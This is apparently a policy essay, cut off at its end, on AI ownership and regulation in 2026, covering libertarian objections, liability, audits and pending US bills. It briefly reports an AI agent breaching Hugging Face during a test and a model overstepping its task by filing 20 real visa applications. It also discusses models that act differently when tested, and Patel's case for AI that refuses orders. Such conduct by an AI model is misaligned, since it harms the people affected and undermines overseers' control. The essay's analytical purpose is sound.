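In Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, recalls a case that shows its limits. In 1971 he was on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railways. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned everyone involved and told them that most members of Congress had truckers and a Teamsters union branch in their districts, and the plan failed. By 1975 Ford was president, inflation was high, and the government was paying for a bankrupt railway. He told his advisers that he wanted a bill within 18 months, and by 1980 everything the committee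 had proposed in 1971 was law. Peltzman concludes that capture theory is better at explaining how companies influence an existing agency than why governments create or abolish one.

Congress stopped officials from choosing which airlines could compete, but it kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and pilots and can still ground an unsafe aeroplane. The airline case is good evidence against letting an agency choose which AI companies may exist, and much weaker evidence against safety tests. But a safety test can also keep out competitors if it costs enough, which was Sacks's complaint about Amodei's proposals. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Hewlett-Packard lobbied for stricter environmental rules to raise its rivals' costs. An AI company that asks for regulation may be doing the same, or it may be frightened of its own product, and the request alone isn't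 enough to tell which.

### Ownership, hard and soft

Thierer published his essay in June 2026, soon after Senator Sanders proposed public shares in the large AI companies. He opposes both outright state ownership and soft nationalisation, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition.

His economic argument follows Hayek and Stigler. Markets reveal which products work by letting many people try, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. A government with part ownership would have to decide which companies deserved support and which uses were acceptable, so companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. He cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that state-owned companies suffer from political interference and that insiders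 use them for patronage and personal enrichment. He also expects government direction to weaken the United States against China by driving out private investment.

*Misalignment by design*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), extends the objection to subsidies, research grants and government contracts. CEI calls these forms of regulation because a government that pays for AI will want to shape it. By that standard, government has always regulated the AI industry. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State* notes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation funded the early research behind neural networks, the technology on which all the leading laboratories rely. The magazine treats this funding as a reason for suspicion. The funding is also a problem for Thierer, whose history of American technology gives most of the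 credit to entrepreneurs.

The argument from free speech is newer and, for AI, more important. People increasingly get news and advice from AI models, so anyone who can influence a model's answers can influence what millions of people believe. Thierer thinks that a government with shares in an AI company would use them to influence those answers. The administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he sees no reason to expect more restraint from officials when a chatbot criticises them. He also points to Brendan Carr, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's jokes about Trump.

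Carr's threats against broadcasters are good evidence that officials will use whatever power they have over speech. But the government doesn't own the broadcasters, and Carr has power over them because they need licences, so the argument counts against licensing AI models as well as against owning them. Ownership adds one danger. When officials press a private company to change what its model says, the company can go to court and invoke the First Amendment. A government that owned the model could argue that the answers were its own speech, which it may choose as it likes.

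Public ownership doesn't always lead to propaganda. The BBC is a public body, and its journalists regularly embarrass the governments that set its income. But its independence rests on a charter and on habits that took decades to form, and a government that took over an AI company in an emergency would have neither. Thierer's argument is weaker when he treats every government stake alike. A small holding of non-voting shares gives officials no formal say over a model's answers, although it does give them a reason to want the company to make money. He prefers to share the gains through broad taxes, which don't give officials that interest in a single company, and he would accept safety rules that apply generally.

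### An industrial revolution or a bomb

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches similar conclusions in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, though he is not a strict libertarian. Writing in March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, he shows some sympathy for the department and says that as defence secretary he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms himself. He argues that no sensible general would rely on Starlink satellites if Elon Musk kept the right to cut them off during any war that he judged Congress hadn't authorised. Like Ball, Patel objects that the government then threatened the company's survival. He sees little point in beating China if the result is a government that nobody may refuse to serve.

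Patel also responds to Thompson and Aschenbrenner, who compared AI to nuclear weapons. He agrees that it is crazy to entrust superintelligence to private companies, but he doesn't see why the Pentagon or the White House would be better. "Nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence," he writes. He rejects the nuclear comparison for two reasons.

Patel's main reason is that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI will have thousands of uses in every part of the economy. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, which also made terrible new weapons possible, including chemical weapons and bombers. Free countries responded by restricting the weapons, not by letting the government requisition any factory it liked. Patel wants to treat AI the same way, with bans on particular destructive uses that would also be wrong if a person carried them out, such as cyberattacks,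 and laws against abuses by the government itself.

He also points out that several companies can build frontier AI. If one refuses to supply the armed forces, the government can buy from another, so it has little excuse for overriding the first company's property rights. He concedes that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead might let it take over the world, it would not be acceptable for that organisation to be a private company. But he expects many competitors, and calls this his main disagreement with people who want state control.

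Patel is almost as worried about regulation as he is about ownership. He accepts that safety measures cost money and slow a company down, which creates a collective action problem that rules could help solve. But he worries that a government could interpret the terms safety advocates use, such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", however it wanted. Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticised the president's tariffs, or call it an autonomy risk because it refused to help them prosecute political enemies. Patel asks what the government would do with a law written for AI, given that in its dispute with Anthropic it had already turned to a 2018 law meant to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of military equipment, and to the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War.

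Patel worries about this partly because he expects AI systems to do most of the work of soldiers, police and civil servants within 20 years. People in those jobs have sometimes refused to obey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm and, against protocol, didn't report an attack. A perfectly obedient AI would have reported one. He therefore wants AI systems to have some moral sense of their own, and wants companies to offer systems with different values so that no government can choose the values for everyone.

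The comparison with industry is better than the comparison with a bomb, but it supports more state oversight than Patel allows. Under Britain's Alkali Act of 1863, inspectors checked that chemical works captured at least 95% of their hydrochloric acid gas. The international ban on chemical weapons also depends on inspections of ordinary civilian plants, because a factory that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve gas. Countries regulated what happened inside factories as well as what people did with the products. Neither measure required the state to own the chemical industry, so the comparison still counts against nationalisation.

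Careful drafting can partly address Patel's worry about vague terms. A law can set thresholds in deaths or dollars, as Anthropic's draft bill does, which leaves officials less room to decide what counts as catastrophic. But a later Congress could loosen the definition, and Patel admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that an ambitious leader couldn't misuse. He also accepts that competition won't prevent government surveillance, which he expects to become very cheap. If many companies can build capable AI, the government needs only one to agree. He therefore ends by asking for laws against such uses, and he says he may change his mind about much of this.

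### Weapons that cannot be aimed

Libertarians who argue from rights start from a basic rule against using force on innocent people. Some technologies may be impossible to use without breaking that rule, so these libertarians can't simply say that a company may build whatever it likes.

Rothbard (1963), in *War, Peace, and the State*, applied the rule to nuclear weapons. Under this rule, you may use force to recover stolen property, but you may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop the thief. A rifle can be aimed at the guilty, but a hydrogen bomb kills everyone for miles around, so Rothbard thought that no one could ever be justified in using or threatening to use one. He condemned even the existence of such weapons and called nuclear disarmament the highest political good of his time. Mises Wire notes that this made him unusual in American politics because he also defended private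 guns, and people who hold one of these views usually reject the other.

Rothbard opposed letting the state hold such weapons, even for safekeeping. He regarded the state as the worst aggressor, because it lives by taxation and its wars kill civilians in other countries. A government can use a nuclear weapon against another country without destroying itself, but not against rebels at home. On this view, if frontier AI is a weapon that nobody can aim, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon may have it.

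Some military AI would pass Rothbard's test, since a drone that recognises its target may kill fewer bystanders than a bomber does. A virus designed with AI and released into a city would clearly fail. The test can therefore distinguish between uses of AI, but it can't be used to judge a general-purpose model that could help with both kinds of use.

Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, turned the idea into a rule about possession. People may own a weapon if they could use it purely in self-defence, without hurting third parties, which depends on how many people live nearby. Under this rule, if only 1,000 people lived on Jupiter, spread evenly, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement. Nobody on Earth could own one, and in a world as crowded as a packed telephone box, even pistols might be illegal.

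Nuclear power stations and laboratories that work with deadly viruses could also kill innocent people for miles around, but the Blocks would allow them because they aren't weapons. A reasonable person would see that a power station is for making electricity. An AI laboratory looks more like a power station than a bomb, since its owners mean to sell a useful service. The Blocks' rule would then let a company run a serious risk of killing everyone by accidentally losing control of its model, while forbidding a collector to keep a live bomb he didn't intend to use.

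Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, think that even the Blocks forbid too much. They argue that only acts can violate rights, and that possession is a condition rather than an act. They also argue that no one can claim self-defence against a man who merely owns a bomb, because he isn't attacking anybody yet. They object to letting the neighbours' fears decide what counts as a threat, since a nervous neighbour could then outlaw an ordinary rifle. They would rather leave the rules to property owners and contracts, and let people who dislike the rules go somewhere else. A nightclub can ban guns, residents can sign a covenant, and insurers can refuse to cover people who keep dangerous things at home.

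By this standard, a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it on its own computers has done nothing wrong. But nobody can escape an engineered pandemic the way they can leave a nightclub or move to a different town. The solution also requires neighbours to make an agreement before anything goes wrong, and for an AI company that means an agreement with everyone alive.

### Prohibition, compensation and the price of risk

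The philosopher Robert Nozick dealt with this problem more directly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), whose fourth chapter is about risk. He imagined each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent, and asked whether people could cross it anyway if they paid compensation afterwards. He thought compensation wasn't enough for serious harms. If anyone could break your arm for a fair price, everybody would live in fear, and people whose arms were never broken would get no compensation for that fear.

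Risk is harder to judge, because a risky act may not end up violating anyone's rights. If imposing any risk were a violation, nobody could drive a car or light a stove, but if only actual harm were, a person could play Russian roulette on a stranger as long as the gun didn't fire. Nozick considered treating a risk as a violation when the probability of harm passes a threshold, which would be lower for worse harms, but he doubted that the natural-rights tradition had a principled way to set it.

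Nozick proposed that a community may forbid an activity that is too risky, but must compensate people if the ban leaves them at a disadvantage. If it forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, it should help with his taxi fares, because driving is a normal part of other people's lives. It owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette with a stranger. Training frontier AI is not a normal part of many people's lives, so a government that stopped a company from doing it on these grounds would probably owe the company little for the lost opportunity, though it would have to show that the risk was high enough.

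Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies libertarian principles to AI developers in a proposal he calls apocalypse insurance. He considers it a form of theft for a company to take risks with other people's lives that it could never pay for. A company could insure itself against ordinary disasters, but an insurer could sell cover against the end of the world cheaply, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Under Soares's proposal, the developer would therefore pay everyone whose life it endangers before taking the risk, and pay each of them enough to make the bargain worthwhile for them.

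As a rough estimate of the cost, suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and each life is again worth $10 million. Each person would be due $100,000, and all eight billion people would be due $800 trillion. Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion, a four-hundredth of that, so its entire value could buy permission for a risk of only about 1 in 40,000. People in poorer countries might accept less money, but many people anywhere would not agree at any price, and each of them would have a right to refuse.

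Soares doesn't expect anyone to set up such a scheme. Nobody has an agreed way to measure the risk or to collect eight billion signatures. He instead wants states to enforce a worldwide halt as a last resort. His argument still shows that someone can demand a halt to AI development and still support free markets, since markets also depend on people not imposing harm or risk on others without their consent.

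### Stopping a developer without owning it

Suppose a man pulls the pin from a grenade in a crowded station. Libertarians would let a bystander knock him down and take the grenade, and a court could later make him pay for any injuries. But the bystander would gain no right to the man's house. Similarly, a company about to release a model that would kill large numbers of people would lose its right to be left alone. The authorities could shut down the computers, delete the model and punish the executives. Their justification for using force would end once they had removed the danger.

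Justifying a government takeover of the company would require more than this. For Rothbard, a government that bought the company with taxes would be using stolen money, and one that kept the model would hold what made the company dangerous. Nozick, who is less strict, defends a minimal state that protects people against force and fraud. Such a state needs weapons, so it could buy AI for its army. Under his argument, though, it could not run the company's medical or office products, or decide what its chatbot says about politics.

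Under apocalypse insurance, a developer without enough cash could offer shares, and if it offered them to everyone, the public would end up owning it. Sanders's fund would also give the public shares, but through a tax and a government-created body. Under Soares's principle, each person would own the shares directly, could sell them, and would have had the right to refuse the bargain. A libertarian could accept this arrangement as widely spread private property.

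Most of these arguments assume the danger is obvious, as with a grenade whose pin has been pulled. Fegley and Dominiak would allow force only against an imminent attack, which might mean waiting until a dangerous model has already been released. Nozick's approach allows earlier action, but someone must judge how great the risk is, and in practice that will be the kind of government agency Stigler distrusted.

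### When there may be no second attempt

The best objection to the libertarian case is that markets and courts make products safer only after something has gone wrong, and some failures leave nobody to make the correction. Normally, companies try new products, customers reject the bad ones, judges award damages, and the next version is safer. Thierer credits the success of the internet to people who were free to experiment, fail and try again. But a good safety record is poor evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of causing one, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and by then its executives might sincerely believe that their methods were safe.

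Libertarians and people close to them have several replies. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay whose author works on AI safety, recommends testing both the risks and the safeguards rather than seeking perfect safety from every imaginable danger. There were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when it collected Americans' phone records, but the author thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. Small failures can also warn of large ones. If a model helps a criminal with a minor attack, its makers may learn of the danger before a later model helps with a major one.

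These are good reasons to demand evidence before giving up freedoms, but they don't fully answer the objection. Neither spies nor terrorists were likely to end civilisation with one success, and nobody can be sure that AI will fail on a small scale first. If a model's abilities improved suddenly, or if it behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, the first clear evidence might come too late.

Another reply is that states can make irreversible mistakes too. CEI fears government with AI more than AI itself, because officials who can watch and classify everyone could also repeat their errors on a scale never possible before. A dictatorship with an obedient AI army might never fall. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the state to run AI, since a national project would face the same technical dangers and add a political one. It is weaker against someone who only wants the state to stop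 certain training runs. A mistaken ban delays useful medicines, and people die as a result, but a later government can usually lift the ban.

Critics also say that libertarians see the danger in governments and miss it in companies. Mises Wire calls the state the "bad actor" with the worst record of all. But Rothbard defined the state as a group that has gained a near-monopoly of violence over a territory, and by that definition a company whose AI could overpower every army would be a state, whatever its legal form. A consistent libertarian should therefore object to it for the same reasons. *All Watched Over* does reject control by any one party, whether the government, a laboratory or the AI. Patel's concession about a sole holder of decisive power is similar, but he would rule out only the private company.

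Someone also has to enforce the rule against reckless developers. If private security firms did it, a rich laboratory could hire a stronger one. Nozick's answer was a state with a monopoly on force and very few other powers. For AI, that means a government strong enough to shut down a multibillion-dollar data centre but with no right to run it. Libertarians disagree about whether such a government would stay within its limits.

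## The case for private development under public rules

Some people accept the warnings about both reckless companies and officials. They want rival companies to keep building frontier AI, with someone outside each company able to check its work and forbid it above some level of danger. Competition keeps several designs in development, so a country doesn't depend on one director's judgment. An outside inspector has less to lose from bad news than the people who built the model. A government that owned the laboratory would have to inspect itself, and a minister who had promised the model by a certain date might also decide whether to delay it.

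Supporters of this position disagree about who should do the checking, who should pay for it and what should follow a bad result.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under a compulsory insurance scheme, a company must buy cover for a set amount of damage before it may release a model. The insurer would have to pay any victims, so it inspects the company, charges careful developers less and may refuse reckless ones. The company pays the premium and passes some of it on to customers.

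AI laboratories could share the cost of accidents as the oil industry does. Under a 1992 convention, the owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must insure against spills. The owner's liability is capped, and a fund financed by oil importers covers further damage up to a second limit. A similar fund for AI would give laboratories a reason to care about their rivals' safety, since each would help pay for the others' accidents.

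But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none yet for an AI catastrophe. Neither an insurer nor the company itself could pay for the worst disasters. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that when a model causes a smaller accident, the court should add punitive damages for the larger disaster the company risked.

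Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for. The expected damage is $10 billion. If the same release has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that reaches court, the judge would add $10 billion ÷ 0.1, or $100 billion, to the award. On average the company would then pay $10 billion for the risk, which equals the expected damage to everyone else.

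This fails if the catastrophe comes without a small accident before it. The court also has to estimate the 0.1%, and if the true chance was 1%, the award is ten times too small. In addition, the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. An accident that cost $100 million would normally support less than $1 billion in punitive damages, a hundredth of what the formula requires.

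### Private auditors with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would hand much of the checking to private regulators. Their proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), works roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum risk that a model will help an amateur make a dangerous virus.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve this.
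3. Every AI company must hire one of them and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fall short.

Private regulators could pay specialists well and change their tests within weeks. Officials would judge outcomes without mastering every method, which partly answers Hayek's objection to planners. But outcomes are hard to judge when the concern is a rare catastrophe. A government can count car crashes, but it can't observe whether the yearly chance of a pandemic is one in a thousand or one in a million.

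Companies would also look for the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and US regulators officially recognised those agencies. The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

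Dean Ball, who criticised the government's treatment of Anthropic, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies supervised by the government would certify developers, who in return would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Developers would pay for certification, but victims would bear part of the cost too. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the patients might be able to sue only the criminal, who may have no money.

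Two California measures of September 2026 take up these ideas. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in court. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

Anthropic opposes giving companies legal protection in return for certification. Its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments published in June 2026, holds that obeying federal rules should give a company no immunity and no presumption in its favour (Anthropic, 2026). Audits would then supplement lawsuits rather than replace them. This seems the better arrangement while auditors are inexperienced, because a victim can still sue over a danger that the auditor missed.

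Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual audits. The company writes a safety plan and pays an outsider to check that it followed the plan. A company could pass by following a weak plan. It could also train, release and replace a model between two audits.

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

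Anthropic's framework contains similar safeguards. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and that a common fund could pay them. The comparison isn't exact, because an auditor can measure the smoke from a chimney but has no similar way to measure a model's willingness to deceive. A second auditor who repeats the work may also make the same mistakes as the first.

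### Checks before release and inside the laboratory

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want the government to check AI models before they reach the public. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer generally couldn't deploy the model until it had followed the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

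Taxpayers would pay for the reviewers. The company would have to wait, and sixty days is a serious delay when its lead over rivals may last only a few months. The deadline stops officials from blocking a model by ignoring it, but it would also lead an understaffed agency to approve dangerous models by default.

A review before deployment can also come too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

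Amodei's answer, proposed in September, is to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could watch training, question staff and examine models that only employees use. A company can pay for them itself, though the Gujarat experiment suggests that a common fund would be safer. Evaluators might also come to share the company's outlook after months of working alongside its staff.

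Seeing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. American bank supervisors have close, continuing access to large banks. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review. Embedded evaluators would similarly need someone obliged to act on their findings.

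### Anthropic's threshold for blocking a model

Anthropic's June framework suggests that a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The company did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations.
- Its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

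The agency could then fine the company, forbid further releases until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these as options and doesn't commit to one design.

In October the company circulated a draft bill in Congress. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, noted on 23 October that nobody had published the full text, so the public accounts rest on a copy that Politico obtained. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a procedure with these steps:

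1. Independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register periodically assess the laboratories and their models. The companies may pay them directly, provided that the pay doesn't depend on the result.
2. If an evaluator finds an imminent risk, the department must hear of it within 72 hours.
3. The department can't stop the model itself. It must ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it.
4. The government can block a model only if there is a foreseeable and imminent danger that it will cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

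No other federal agency could halt the model, which would probably prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Export controls kept two Anthropic models offline for over two weeks at that time, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill matches the framework, but the draft is narrower in several respects. Under the June options, a company that skipped its evaluation could face a block on new models, whereas the draft seems to require proof of imminent danger. The framework also covers AI that automates dangerous research, which isn't one of the draft's three sources of danger. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In June Anthropic opposed this unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework.

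Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce. But he thinks companies that draft their own rules tend to set standards they can meet, and he expects the definition of "imminent" to matter more than the numerical thresholds. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people within the next three years. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, but a judge might not call the danger imminent, whereas a model about to kill 51 people would easily qualify. Congress could instead set the threshold by expected harm, which would cover both cases, but judges would then have to rely on probabilities that experts dispute.

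### What is binding at the end of 2026

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it asks of companies | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the riskiest models, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents | Yes, for models sold in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and report critical incidents | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Federal review of new models | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | No |
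| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| Incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force | Disclose incidents at once and repair the harm | Officials call it an obligation but have named no penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act and American AI Security Act | Accept audits, shutdown orders or NSA reviews | No, Congress has not passed them |

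The European Union has the strongest powers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can only remove a model from the European market, so it can't stop anyone from training one in California.

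The White House Accord, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, has no such force. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose a lenient auditor. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories did agree that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

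On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and that their board committees "will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These dates will make it easier to see which companies have kept their promises, but missing one is not against the law.

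Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to make recommendations. At the meeting, it also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

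The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic reported this itself, and the task force then told all developers that they must disclose such incidents. Its statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Clayton as telling developers, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and reports that the task force is considering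 mandatory reporting.

Congress has several stronger proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A full year of defiance would cost at most $7.3 billion, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's value in November, so a determined company might pay. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might not apply to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced.

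The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its authors disagree about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties in several areas, but Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author, now wants it to override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

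The president could veto any such bill. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Wiblin notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. He thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract that much support, and that Congress could attach other rules to bills the government can't do without.

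### Open Global Investment

Safety rules don't determine who should own the companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom, who put forward the vulnerable world hypothesis, describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and let investors anywhere in the world buy shares. The host government sets safety rules for the companies and gives investors some assurance that it won't seize them. The companies strengthen their own governance, and countries add international agreements where they can.

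Bostrom compares this model with three kinds of public project: a national one like the Manhattan Project, a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, and a body like Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites. He considers his own model very imperfect, but it uses existing company law and stock markets, so countries could adopt it quickly if AGI were close. It also gives foreigners a reason to cooperate. A country with no part in an American state project might try to steal its work or race against it, whereas one whose pension funds owned shares in the leading company would lose less by coming second.

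Broad ownership might also make shareholders more careful. Suppose an investor holds $1,000 of shares in an AI company and $100,000 of other assets. A risky release would raise the AI shares by 10%, a gain of $100, but would carry a 1% chance of halving the value of everything else she owns. Her expected loss on those assets is $500, so she should vote against the release. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company would find the release much more attractive, because he has no other assets to lose. The investor's vote helps only if she knows about the risk and her shares carry real voting power.

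Two problems remain. First, shares go to people with money, and the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of humanity owned about 2% of the world's wealth. Senator Sanders's fund would at least give Americans their shares for free. Second, the promise not to seize the company is least reliable when it is most needed, because a government that believed AI would decide a war would have a strong reason to break it. Anthropic's public listing resembles the first part of Bostrom's model, since foreigners can now buy its shares, but no agreement specific to AI protects those shares from seizure.

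### Would audits lead to capture or control?

Libertarians expect companies to shape any system of audits to keep out competitors. David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs is one form of this objection, and thresholds can deal with much of his complaint. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million of revenue would spend 4% of it and one with $50 billion only 0.04%, but a start-up below the thresholds would pay nothing. Duties that grow with the size of the developer would reduce the remaining unfairness among those covered.

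The kind of power an agency has also matters. An agency that can act only after a failed safety test has less to offer companies than the Civil Aeronautics Board had, although companies could still lobby for tests that only they know how to pass.

Audits could also give officials a way to control what models say, for example if a president disliked a chatbot's opinions. Several of Anthropic's suggestions would make this harder. The agency could act only on listed grounds, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and might have to persuade a judge.

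Officials can influence companies without formal rules, and that influence can be harder to see. Officials finished the framework for the voluntary federal reviews by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release so that Congress and the public could oversee the reviewers. If neither the public nor a court has seen the rules, a company can't easily prove that officials have treated it worse than a rival. Someone who fears political control therefore has a reason to prefer a narrow, published law to an informal agreement.

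### Can a state check what it does not build?

Supporters of state control reply that rules accomplish little if officials don't understand the technology. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. A flaw in the plane's flight-control software then contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. AI is even harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist, and Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers.

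This objection is strong against the Accord, under which the companies choose their own examiners, but weaker against a government that employs good testers. Britain set up an institute in 2023 that tests frontier models without owning a laboratory. Hiring 500 specialists at $1 million a year each would cost the United States $500 million a year, one four-thousandth of Anthropic's value. The testers would also need computing power and a legal right to see models and training records, since a company can withdraw voluntary access when the results become embarrassing.

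A developer's staff might still know how to bring out abilities that outside evaluators miss. Embedding evaluators in the company and protecting whistleblowers can make this less likely. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test is a harder problem, because even its developers may not know what it can do. Nationalising the company would not solve that problem, since the same scientists would probably be running the same tests.

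## What the control of nuclear technology shows

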